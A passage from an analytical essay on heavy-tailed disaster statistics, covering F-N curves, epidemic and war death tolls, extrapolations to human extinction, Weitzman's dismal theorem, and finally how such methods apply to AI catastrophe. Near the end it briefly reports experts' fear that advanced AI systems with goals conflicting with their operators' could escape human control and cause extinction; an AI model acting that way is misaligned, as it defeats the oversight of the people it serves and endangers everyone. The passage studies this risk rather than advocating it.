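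Even the recent part of the list is incomplete. It has no epidemic that began between 1975 and 2007, although a meningitis epidemic in West Africa killed about 25,000 people in 1996 and 1997. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics worldwide from 1990 to 2019, though most of them probably killed fewer than 1,000 people. For older periods, *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* grades 1,776 records from 2,500 years by their consequences. These records could help find missing epidemics, but someone would have to convert each grade into a death toll before plotting it on an F-N curve. Corral thinks epidemiologists and historians, not statisticians, should compile a better list.

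Even a complete list would mix epidemics that occurred under very different conditions. Three of the 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths struck Mexico in the sixteenth century, after Europeans had brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. Medieval plague spread before modern travel and medicine existed.

### An epidemic that has already killed a million people

When Corral first submitted the longer paper, COVID-19 had killed about a million people. He asked what final death toll we should expect for an epidemic that has already killed that many, and presented the answer as a mathematical exercise, not a forecast.

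The simplest estimate of the expected toll is the average for the 18 past epidemics with at least a million deaths, which is 21 million. (The tolls in Cirillo and Taleb's preprint average 19 million.) Half of the 18 killed two million people or fewer, and the average drops to 12 million without the Black Death. The log-normal distribution gives an expected toll of about 109 million. The power law gives an infinite one because its tail exponent, α, is below 1.

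An infinite expected toll is impossible, but the log-normal also assigns some probability to epidemics that kill more people than exist. Under Corral's fit, these epidemics contribute 57% of the expected toll. The next table shows the results with a limit of 7.7 billion deaths, applied in the two ways described in the second section.

| Method | No upper limit | No events beyond the limit | Excess placed at the limit |
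|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past epidemics | 21 million | – | – |
| Log-normal | 109 million | 54 million | 68 million |
| Power law, α = 0.45 | infinite | 114 million | 249 million |

(Corral's formula with his published parameters gives 127 million, not 109 million, for the log-normal without a limit. The two limited figures use the same parameters.)

All these estimates come from the same 72 epidemics, and the two models fit them about equally well because they differ little within the range of recorded death tolls. Once an epidemic has killed a million people, its chance of surpassing the Black Death is about 6% under the log-normal and 11% under the power law. Of the 18 recorded epidemics that passed a million deaths, one (6%) reached the Black Death's toll. The chance of more than a billion deaths is 1.2% under the log-normal and 4.5% under the power law. No recorded epidemic can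 help us choose between these last two estimates, yet each percentage point adds at least ten million expected deaths.

Corral warns against choosing the curve's shape near the limit for convenience, because the result depends on that shape as well as on the limit.

Corral's simulations also show why the historical average looks moderate. Most of the records he simulated from a log-normal distribution had an average close to the real record's 21 million, although the distribution's true mean was about five times higher. Corral agrees that log-normal risks can be enormous and that a cautious planner might prefer the power law because it assigns more probability to extreme tolls, but he objects to treating that choice as a finding from the data.

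### Why α might be one half

We might be able to identify the distribution from a theory of how epidemics grow if we can't identify it from the record. Corral considers a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average equal to the reproduction number R. A fixed fraction of those infected die. If R is below 1, outbreaks stay small and their sizes have an exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or, in an unlimited population, grows forever.

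The critical point is R = 1, where the sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The chance that a chain of infections lasts at least n generations is proportional to 1/n when n is large.
2. The average number of people infected in each generation stays at one, counting the chains that have died out. The few chains that survive for n generations must therefore have roughly n people infected at that point, which makes about n² infections in total.
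3. An outbreak with at least N infections therefore has to last about √N generations, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/√N, or N^(−1/2).

Real diseases have many different values of R, so this result would matter little unless something pushed large epidemics towards the critical point. Corral suggests that control measures do this. When deaths rise, governments and individuals respond in ways that lower R, ideally to slightly below 1. If R stays near 1 for much of the course of large epidemics, their death tolls could have a power-law tail with α near 1/2.

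Corral's estimate of 0.45, with a standard error of 0.10, and Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.20, are roughly compatible with that value. Corral's estimate of 0.34 from the 43 largest epidemics is about three standard errors below it, although small epidemics missing from the data could explain the difference.

The theory needs R to be very close to 1. If the number of people each person infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the sizes of chains that start from one case stop following the power law at around 20,000 infections when R is 0.99 and around 200 when R is 0.9. For R to keep returning to 1, control measures would have to tighten whenever an epidemic grew and weaken whenever it shrank. That may describe parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is a poor description of the Black Death.

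The model also assumes that people never run out of others to infect, that a fixed fraction of infected people die, and that the number infected by one person has a finite variance. Superspreading, in which a few people infect many others, can break the last assumption. Surprisingly, if the number infected by each person followed a power law, α would rise above 1/2 and the tail would be steeper. Corral concludes that a power-law tail is theoretically reasonable, but that this does not strengthen the evidence from the historical list.

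Exponential growth can produce a heavy tail more simply. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* notes that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin-tailed distribution while the death toll has an infinite mean. Suppose deaths multiply by e^g over some period, where g follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.62. The multiple then follows a power law with ξ = 1.62, the value that Cirillo and Taleb estimated. Doubling g from 5 to 10 raises the multiple from about 150 to 22,000, so a forecaster whose estimate of g is off by a factor of two could be wrong about deaths by a factor of more than 100.

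### Deaths per person per year

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured epidemics differently. They define intensity as

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population at the start)

and express it in deaths per thousand people per year. They chose intensity because it determines how well health services can cope, and because it has no fixed upper limit. An epidemic that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 2,000 per thousand per year.

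Epidemics can rank very differently by intensity than by total deaths. Marani and colleagues put the 1918 influenza at 32 million deaths and an intensity of 5.7. Cirillo and Taleb's figures for the plague pandemic that began in 1855 are 18.5 million deaths over 105 years, so its intensity is only about 0.14, one fortieth of the influenza's.

The record covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have a known death toll. It counts overlapping epidemics of the same disease as one event and leaves out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. The curve is fitted only to epidemics up to 1945 because treatments became common after the Second World War.

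A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71. This α describes intensity and can't replace the α for deaths. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the duration of epidemics varies with their severity, and Marani and colleagues say nobody has yet established that relationship.

Marani et al. assumed that the shape of the curve stays the same over time but the number of epidemics per year changes. They estimated the present rate from the epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) replaced their original return times with much longer ones.

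| Intensity | Original return time (years) | Corrected return time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza (5.7) | 400 | 877 (730 to 1,081) |
| COVID-19 as it happened (0.33) | 59 | 129 (120 to 140) |
| COVID-19 without control measures (2.63) | 209 | 523 (450 to 622) |

The last row assumes that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures. The chance of at least one epidemic that intense in 100 years falls from 38% to 17%. The corrected copy of the paper still gives the wrong figure, 38%, in its summary box.

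The corrected intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Marani and colleagues calculated them by varying each historical intensity by up to 50%, which covers errors in the record but not chance variation in the number of epidemics. Their formula and corrected return times imply that they counted only about six epidemics in the 20 years to 2019. A count of six is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 13 per 20 years, so with chance variation alone, the return time for the 1918 influenza could be anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,400 years.

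The same influenza would have had a return time of only 181 years around 1918, because epidemics were more frequent then. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the return time from 877 to 292 years. In a conference abstract from before the correction, they extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would be nearly 100 times as intense as that of 1918, the most intense in the data.

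### Simulated pandemics

Insurers usually estimate rare losses from simulated events instead of a short record. *Pandemic risk* describes the resulting curve, which gives the yearly probability of a pandemic above each level of severity. The area under this curve is the expected severity, as with an F-N curve. The paper calibrated its curve using past moderate and severe influenza pandemics.

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulate epidemics. Their model includes the transmission of animal viruses to humans, international travel, and conflicts or weak governments that delay a response. A technical annex to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the volume that contains their chapter, describes a separate random spread model for each disease. Madhav and colleagues collect the simulated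 epidemics in a catalogue and count how often each death toll is exceeded. They prefer this method because the historical record is short, under-reports deaths and hides trends.

The model gives an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and 26,000 from Ebola and similar fevers. In the model, an event as deadly as COVID-19 has a yearly probability of 2 to 3%, or a return time of 33 to 50 years. A summary by the Center for Global Development gives a probability of 4.2% a year for a respiratory pandemic with about ten million deaths, or 35% in a decade and 66% in 25 years. The two estimates are consistent if the model's toll for COVID-19 is well above ten million, as estimates of excess deaths suggest.

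These return times are much shorter than the corrected 129 years from Marani and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because one study ranks epidemics by total deaths and the other by deaths per person per year. Madhav and colleagues also include a rising rate of new diseases from animals, while Marani and colleagues use the number of epidemics recorded in the past 20 years. The newer chapter does not add independent support for the higher risk, because the 2023 working paper by Madhav and colleagues already gave the same 2 to 3%.

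Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. The estimates leave out bacterial diseases, diseases spread by insects, established diseases such as HIV/AIDS, unidentified pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Three of the five deadliest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list were plague, which is bacterial, and one was HIV/AIDS. Only the remaining one, the 1918 influenza, is a type the model covers.

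Any check of the simulated average of 2.5 million deaths a year against history also depends mostly on the 1918 pandemic. If we scale deaths from the influenza pandemics since 1918 to today's population and add 14.9 million deaths for COVID-19, the average is 0.7 million deaths a year with the lowest estimate for 1918 and 3.3 million with the highest. The simulated average lies within that range, but an average less than half as large would too.

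## Can a fitted curve be extended beyond the largest event on record?

Most of the expected deaths in the tail fitted to historical epidemics come from epidemics deadlier than any on record, so the estimate depends on the shape of the F-N curve beyond the data. The curve could continue in a straight line, bend below that line or rise above it.

The simplest way to bend a power law is to truncate it at an upper limit H, as in the earlier example of an aircraft with 300 people on board. If u is the threshold, the truncated curve is

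F(N) = F(u) × (N^(−α) − H^(−α)) / (u^(−α) − H^(−α))

for death tolls between u and H, and zero above H. If events that would exceed the limit instead kill everyone exposed, the curve stays straight up to H and then drops vertically, in a sharp cut-off.

A tapered power law has no fixed limit, but very large events become progressively rarer:

F(N) = F(u) × (u/N)^α × e^(−(N − u)/θ)

Here θ is the size around which the curve bends. The exponential factor is close to 1 for events much smaller than θ, about 0.37 at θ, and almost zero at ten times θ.

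A curve rises above the line if large events set off something that smaller ones do not, as Sornette proposes for "dragon kings" among nuclear accidents. Hanson (2007) suggests social collapse as one such mechanism in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Modern societies need electricity, water, transport and many other specialized systems, and a long failure of one can bring down the rest. In his illustration, only one in fifty of those who survive a near-extinction disaster also survives the collapse that follows. New technology could have a similar effect. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* notes that nuclear weapons increase the worst-case damage from war, and a curve fitted to wars fought without them can't include that increase.

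### What a century of records can distinguish

Suppose a hazard causes one event a year with at least 1,000 deaths, and α is 0.7. The table shows how many events of each size we would expect in 100 years if the curve continues straight to 8 billion deaths, if it is truncated at 100 million, and if it tapers with θ at 10 million.

| Curve | 100,000 or more deaths | 1 million or more | 10 million or more | 100 million or more | Mean deaths per event |
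|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.98 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 272,000 |
| Truncated | 3.95 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0 | 71,000 |
| Tapered | 3.94 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.000001 | 45,000 |

On any of these curves, a century would typically have about four events with 100,000 deaths and perhaps one with a million. Chance alone often changes a count of four by two, so the differences in the first column are far too small to detect, even though the mean differs by a factor of six across the curves.

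If all 100 events killed fewer than 100 million people, the record would be only 3% more probable under the truncated curve than under the straight one. The record would need about 10,000 such events to be 20 times as probable under the truncated curve, even for someone who already knew α and the limit. One event with more than 100 million deaths would rule out the truncated curve, but the straight curve gives only a 3% chance of seeing one in a century.

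The power cuts from the third section show the same problem in real data. The largest had 1,540 outages, and Ahmad and Dobson roughly estimate that a blackout of the whole system would have 5,000. Truncating their fitted power law at 5,000 lowers the expected number of blackouts with at least 1,540 outages over six years from 0.75 to 0.59, and one occurred in that time. They argue that extending the line is better than ignoring larger blackouts, because those dominate the risk. That is a good reason to include the tail, but it doesn't establish where the tail ends.

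### Extrapolating to the end of civilization

Several estimates of the risk of human extinction come from extending a power law beyond the largest event on record. Hanson did this for wars, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) did it for biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. A similar calculation exists for terrorist attacks of all kinds.

| Extrapolation | α | Distance beyond the largest recorded event | Result per year |
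|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, war, hard cut-off | 0.41 | 2.6 factors of ten | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hanson, war, soft cut-off | 0.41 | 10 factors of ten in severity | 1 in 500,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biological war | 0.41 | 2.5 factors of ten | 1 in 2 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, bioterrorism | 0.5 | About 6 factors of ten | 1 in 700,000 |
| Terrorism of all kinds | 1.4 | 6.5 factors of ten | 1 in 17 billion |

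Hanson's two results use the same record and the same exponent. With the hard cut-off, a disaster of severity S kills S people until nobody is left. With the soft cut-off, the number of deaths D in a population T is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

so a disaster with a severity equal to the population kills half of it, and one nine times as severe kills 90%. This represents differences in people's ability to survive, because of where they live or what they have stored. Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors living near each other. To leave fewer than 100 people out of 6.6 billion, the severity would have to be 66 million times the population.

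The choice of cut-off therefore changes the answer by a factor of 500, and we can't use any war on record to choose between them. The exponent matters too. Clauset's later fit to wars between states, with α = 0.53, gives about 1 in 5,000 a year with the hard cut-off and 1 in 70 million with the soft one. Hanson treats the power law as a reference case and calls his analysis "very crude". His comparison of the two cut-offs may be more useful. With the hard one, almost no disaster leaves humanity close to the minimum number of survivors it needs, so refuges would hardly help. With the soft one, halving that minimum would cut the extinction risk by about a quarter.

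Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one bioterrorist attack a year and calculate the chance that it kills more than 5 billion people as (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 14 in a million. They then assume that a tenth of such attacks lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks lowers the risk to about 3 in 100 million.

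Uncertainty in the exponent is a larger problem. The estimate of 0.5 comes from the 19 chemical and biological attacks in the terrorism record and has a standard error of 0.2. Lowering the exponent by one standard error, to 0.3, gives an annual risk of 1 in 8,000, while raising it to 0.7 gives 1 in 60 million.

Their estimate for biological war has an error in the opposite direction. They assume a new war every two years and use (5 billion)^(−0.41) as the chance that it kills more than 5 billion people, which implies one such war in 19,000 years. But this formula starts the power law at one death, whereas lists of wars normally start at 1,000 battle deaths. Starting there makes the result 17 times as high, or about one war in 1,100 years, close to Hanson's figure. (The much lower risk in the table also includes their assumptions that a tenth of these wars would be biological and a tenth of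 those would lead to extinction.)

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this method "naive" and use it only for rough comparisons. They also report an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 4,600 a year. Another estimate they report, from a model based on laboratory accidents and misuse, is as low as 1.6 in 100 million a year. Even with the lowest estimates, they find that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity, but that result depends on counting some 10^16 years of future life.

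For terrorism of all kinds, the extrapolation gives a probability of extinction of about 3 in a billion over 50 years. Extending the fit by Clauset and colleagues to 8 billion deaths gives about 0.5 in a billion. Lowering α from 1.38 to 1.29 would account for the difference. α varied much more than that across their two-year fits, and a value of 1 would give about 1 in a million, while 1.5 would give about 1 in 24 billion. All these figures assume that weapons and the number of attacks stay the same.

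### Why a mechanism is better evidence

Extending a straight F-N curve beyond the record is justified only if the process that produced it also operates at larger sizes. Understanding that process can show where it stops. A river can carry only so much water, a wildfire ends when it runs out of fuel, and an earthquake cannot rupture more fault than exists. These facts constrain the largest events even if none has occurred, whereas the record alone does not fix an upper limit, because many curves with different upper ends fit it.

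A proposed limit can be wrong, however. Pisarenko and Rodkin (2014), in *Statistical Analysis of Natural Disasters and Related Losses*, recall that many seismologists had ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake near Japan because historical records going back to 599 contained none and the plate boundary seemed too fragmented for the necessary rupture of about 1,000 kilometres. The Tōhoku earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9. A physical limit deserves more weight than a straight-line extrapolation only if there is good evidence for the mechanism behind it.

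Asteroid impacts are a better case because astronomers can measure their size and frequency without counting deaths. Telescopes show how many asteroids of each size cross the Earth's orbit, and craters are evidence of past impacts. Impact frequency falls roughly as a power law in energy, with α near 0.8 on one published curve. At a given speed and density, energy is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so α for diameter is about 2.4.

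The asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was about 60 metres across. If one of that size arrives every 1,000 years (estimates vary), an asteroid one kilometre across should arrive about every 860,000 years and one ten kilometres across about every 200 million years. The last figure is plausible, since the impact associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, involved an asteroid roughly ten kilometres across. Hanson gives an α of about 1 for impact energy, which over this range would mean a ten-kilometre impact only once every 4.6 billion years, about the age of the Earth. Geological evidence can therefore help choose between exponents, which a list of human deaths could not do.

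Deaths have to be calculated separately. Posner (2008) points out that the Siberian asteroid might have killed millions if it had exploded above a major city. A much larger one could cause human extinction wherever it struck, through shock waves, fire, tsunamis and blocked sunlight. Above some size, an impact would threaten harvests worldwide instead of causing only a regional disaster. The death toll would then rise much faster than the energy, and the F-N curve could lie above a line fitted to smaller impacts. We can predict this from the mechanism even though there are almost no recorded deaths from asteroids.

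Astronomers have found most near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre and can calculate from their orbits whether any will hit the Earth in the next century. If none will, the long-run frequency of impacts overstates the near-term risk, which an F-N curve cannot show.

### The largest event in a set period

For most hazards, we do not independently know how often the largest events occur, so the mean remains unreliable. One solution is to estimate a quantile of the largest event instead. Pisarenko and Rodkin (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions in Disaster Analysis*, argue that the "maximum possible earthquake", which seismologists often use in risk assessments, is too unstable to be useful. They instead estimate the size that the largest event in the next T years will not exceed, with a chosen probability q.

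Suppose events above the threshold u happen at random at a rate of λ a year, and their sizes follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale β and tail index ξ. The chance that none of them exceeds x in T years is

exp(−λT × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ))

Setting this equal to q and solving for x gives the quantile:

Q = u + (β/ξ) × ((λT / ln(1/q))^ξ − 1)

The 2014 book applies this to a worldwide catalogue of earthquake magnitudes since 1976. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure, so its distribution can have a negative ξ, which gives it an upper limit at u + β/|ξ|.

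| Threshold magnitude | Earthquakes above it | ξ | Estimated upper limit | 95% quantile for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 324 | −0.163 | 10.11 | 9.13 |
| 7.5 | 82 | −0.060 | 13.31 | 9.27 |

Raising the threshold increases the estimated limit by 3.2, which means about 63,000 times as much energy, but increases the quantile by only 0.14. The estimated limit is unstable because its formula divides by ξ, which is close to zero.

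The method also works for deaths. In the hundred-year example above, the 95% quantile for the next ten years is 1.9 million deaths on the straight curve, 1.7 million on the truncated curve and 1.5 million on the tapered one. Someone preparing for the next decade could therefore make similar plans without knowing which curve is right.

Pisarenko and Rodkin also fitted the logarithms of Japanese earthquake deaths since 1900. They estimate an upper limit of 6.8 million deaths, which they consider unrealistic, and a 95% quantile of 460,000 for ten years. The quantile is probably a mistake, since their formula and published parameters give about 57,000. The lower figure also fits the record better, because in those 113 years only the 1923 earthquake killed more than 57,000 people.

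Unlike the mean, the 95% quantile leaves out the worst 5% of decades, which contribute most of the expected deaths if α is well below 1 and the upper limit is high. Quantiles also become less stable over longer periods. For 50 years, the three curves in the example give quantiles of 19, 13 and 7 million deaths, and as T increases further, each quantile approaches the upper limit of its curve, if the curve has one.

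### Averaging over exponents

An analyst who still needs a frequency for very large events can average the curves for all plausible values of α, weighting each curve by the probability of its α. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.6. The table compares the average of these two curves with a single curve at the middle value, 1.3.

| Size as a multiple of the threshold | α = 1.0 | α = 1.6 | Average of the two curves | α = 1.3 |
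|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 63 million |

Near the threshold, averaging makes little difference. At a million times the threshold, the averaged probability of an event is about 30 times the probability under the middle value of α, because almost all of it comes from the flatter curve. Uncertainty about α therefore makes the predicted tail heavier. This supports Millett and Snyder-Beattie's remark that when a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, greater uncertainty usually implies greater risk.

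The ten invented disasters from the first section show the effect with a full range of exponents. If we start by giving equal weight to equal proportional ranges of α and then update on n events, the average curve has a simple formula:

P(an event kills N or more) = (1 + ln(N/u)/S)^(−n)

where S is the sum of the logarithms ln(x/u), or 18.06 for the ten disasters. The implied wait for a million-death event falls from 2,900 years with the single best estimate of α to about 690 years. For a billion deaths, it falls from about 130,000 years to 5,700.

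This average curve eventually becomes flatter than any power law, so without an upper limit its mean is infinite, however long the record. Even with 1,000 events and an estimated α of 3, the probability that α is below 1 is less than 1 in 10^180 but not zero, which is enough to make the mean infinite. With a limit of 8 billion deaths, that possibility adds a negligible amount to the mean. The limit matters far more for the ten invented disasters, because their α is likely to be below 1.

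### The dismal theorem

Weitzman applied this idea to economics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A normal distribution with a known spread has thin tails. But if an economist has to estimate the spread from limited data, averaging over the possible values gives Student's *t*-distribution, which has much fatter tails. No finite record can remove this effect entirely, because the extreme tail always depends partly on the economist's prior assumptions.

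Weitzman combined these tails with the common assumption that a lost unit of consumption matters more the poorer people are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would justify giving up almost everything today to make the worst future slightly less bad.

Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He took a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C from 22 studies, then added the greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures feedback, and these releases raise g by about 0.067. That turns 7°C into 11.5°C and 10°C into 22.6°C, because a small increase in g has a large effect when g is close to 1. He calls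 the resulting probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They are also dated, as the IPCC's 2021 assessment found that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5°C.

He kept the result finite by putting a bound on how bad the extinction of civilization could be, analogous to the value economists place on preventing one death. The conclusion then depends heavily on that bound, just as expected deaths depend on the upper limit when α is below 1.

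Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone isn't enough for the theorem. His simplified version is easier to compare with an F-N curve if we write y for 1/c, where c is consumption, so that a large y means a severe collapse. Suppose y has a power-law tail with exponent α, and the loss of welfare grows as y^(r − 1), where r is above 1 and measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite only if

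α > r − 1

When r is 2, α must be above 1, which is the familiar condition for a finite mean. With r = 3.5, α must be above 2.5, so a tail can have a finite mean and still produce an infinite expected loss of welfare.

Nordhaus considers unlimited losses unrealistic. He imagines an asteroid that could destroy the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's welfare function, we should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies do not behave this way, and if extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite. He also argues that evidence from ancient climates puts an upper bound on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in consumption do not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply.

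Nordhaus and Weitzman agree on more than their dispute suggests, since Weitzman also needed a bound. Nordhaus accepts that rare events can dominate a decision without making it impossible, and his paper includes a practical way to check whether a decision is still possible. Planners deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings could first consider only earthquakes expected at least once a century, then include those expected once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, they can use that value even if the tail strongly influences it. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the analysis has no stable answer.

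He adds that Weitzman's theorem does not include any policies. A large expected loss is a reason to act only if some action would reduce it. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, counting them would raise the expected loss without changing which policy is best.

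## What can heavy-tailed disaster records say about AI catastrophe?

An F-N curve needs a measure of severity for every event, but the public records of AI failures are mostly lists of reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative logged 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). These counts show roughly how often people report incidents, but not the probability that an incident kills N or more people, because a chatbot's false statement and a fatal accident each count as one. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation incidents dominate, and few of those would have a death toll.

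Even counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a 2026 paper in which Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply cases by about 4 and the higher rate by about 11. Eling warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, because they also reflect reporting habits, the spread of AI and changes in what each database covers.

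Depending on how AI is defined, the record may not contain even one event with hundreds of deaths. Automated flight-control software contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, but that software followed fixed rules and few people would call it AI. AI has not clearly been the main cause of any disaster with thousands of deaths, but this is weak evidence about the tail. Even if such disasters happened at random once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of none in the three years from 2023 to 2025.

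Insurance claims at least put a monetary value on losses. The insurer Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros and thinks such cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million, IT-Online reports. But insurers often file AI losses under older categories such as cyber or product liability, and they pay only up to the policy limit. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. A record of payments under that policy could therefore never contain a larger loss, however heavy the tail of actual losses.

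Records of hacking and data theft are larger. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses one to check a model of losses from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It checks only whether the model includes the right kinds of loss, and it explicitly does not use the frequency of cyber incidents to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

### The argument from analogy

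Without a usable record, the case for a heavy tail in AI harms has to rest on analogy. Epidemics, wars and nuclear accidents can all escalate, and published fits for them often have α below 1. AI failures might escalate too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so one defect could reach thousands of companies at once. If α for AI harms were below 1, most of the expected harm would come from events far larger than any so far.

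If the death tolls of AI accidents are heavy-tailed, a falling rate of small accidents may barely reduce expected deaths. Suppose that fatal AI accidents follow a power law with α = 0.7, from 1 death up to 8 billion, and that better safeguards prevent 80% of the accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths but none of the larger ones. The number of fatal accidents falls by 79%, but expected deaths fall by only 0.6%. At α = 1.3, the same safeguards would prevent 70% of expected deaths.

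Safeguards that prevented accidents of every size equally would cut expected deaths by 80% in both cases. So besides a flat slope, the argument requires some reason to think that what prevents small failures does not prevent large ones. A count of small incidents can neither provide that reason nor refute it.

The rate of AI incidents per unit of use may be falling. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, built one index of incidents involving the most capable AI models and another of how much people use them. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and too short to support strong conclusions. The yearly number of incidents still quadrupled over the period, so an F-N curve per year would have risen while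 a curve per unit of use would have fallen. As with dams, the choice of denominator depends on whose risk we want to know.

### Which disasters resemble AI?

An analogy also requires choosing a comparison class, and the possible classes have very different slopes. The table shows, for four values of α from earlier sections, how many events with at least 1,000 deaths there would be for each event with at least 800 million, a tenth of the world's population. It assumes that each line stays straight that far.

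| Comparison class | α | Events with 1,000 or more deaths for each one with 800 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 0.34 | 100 |
| Chemical and biological attacks | 0.5 | 900 |
| Wars between states | 0.53 | 1,300 |
| Terrorist attacks of all kinds | 1.38 | 140 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a million. We would also have to multiply by the frequency of AI disasters with 1,000 deaths, which is unknown because none has occurred.

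Each class fits some kind of AI failure. Software that copies itself between computers resembles an epidemic, and criminals who use AI to plan an attack resemble other terrorists. An industrial robot can only hurt people within reach, so its accidents should have a steep curve, like collisions between trains and cars. But the slopes in those records come from particular mechanisms, such as the number of seats in a car or control measures that may hold an epidemic near R = 1. Nobody has shown that AI harms share any of these mechanisms, and the label "AI" covers failures with nothing in common except the technology. Even within a single utility, the power cuts in the third section had α between 0.5 and 2.5 depending on their cause.

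It is also unclear what would count as one event. If a faulty update to a widely used medical system led to one death in each of 1,000 hospitals, a database might list 1,000 incidents with one death each or a single disaster with 1,000 deaths. The curve would be steep in the first case and flat in the second. Trout and colleagues point out that a provider can update every copy of an AI system at once, whereas companies do not update all their employees' minds at once.

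AI changes faster than any hazard discussed so far. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean roughly 500-fold growth in three years. A curve drawn from incidents since 2023 would therefore combine chatbots that only answered questions with agents that spend money and change computer code. Trout and colleagues conclude that models based on past losses will always lag behind. Marani and colleagues could let the frequency of epidemics vary while keeping the shape of the curve fixed, but there is no reason to expect the shape to stay fixed for AI.

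### A separate lump of probability

The analogy depends on an AI catastrophe being at the far end of the same F-N curve as smaller accidents, but it could instead be a different kind of event with its own probability. Trout and colleagues mention some experts' fear that people could lose control of advanced systems whose goals conflict with their operators' goals, and that this could end in human extinction. A system capable of that would differ in kind from a chatbot that invents a refund policy.

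If p is the yearly probability of such an event and it kills everyone, the F-N curve becomes

F(N) = F from ordinary accidents + p

for every N up to the limit H, and expected deaths rise by p × H. On logarithmic axes, the lump looks like a flat shelf at height p that runs out to the limit. The second section also placed some probability exactly at the limit, but there the fitted line determined how much. Here p can have any value.

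Suppose we had a good record of AI accidents, with 100 fatal ones a year and a reassuringly steep α of 1.3. With a limit of 8 billion deaths, the fitted curve gives 433 expected deaths a year. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would add 8,000 expected deaths a year, or 95% of the new total. Any annual extinction probability above 1 in 18 million would add more expected deaths than the entire curve. With α = 0.7, the curve gives 218,000 expected deaths a year, and the extinction probability would have to exceed 1 in 37,000 to add more.

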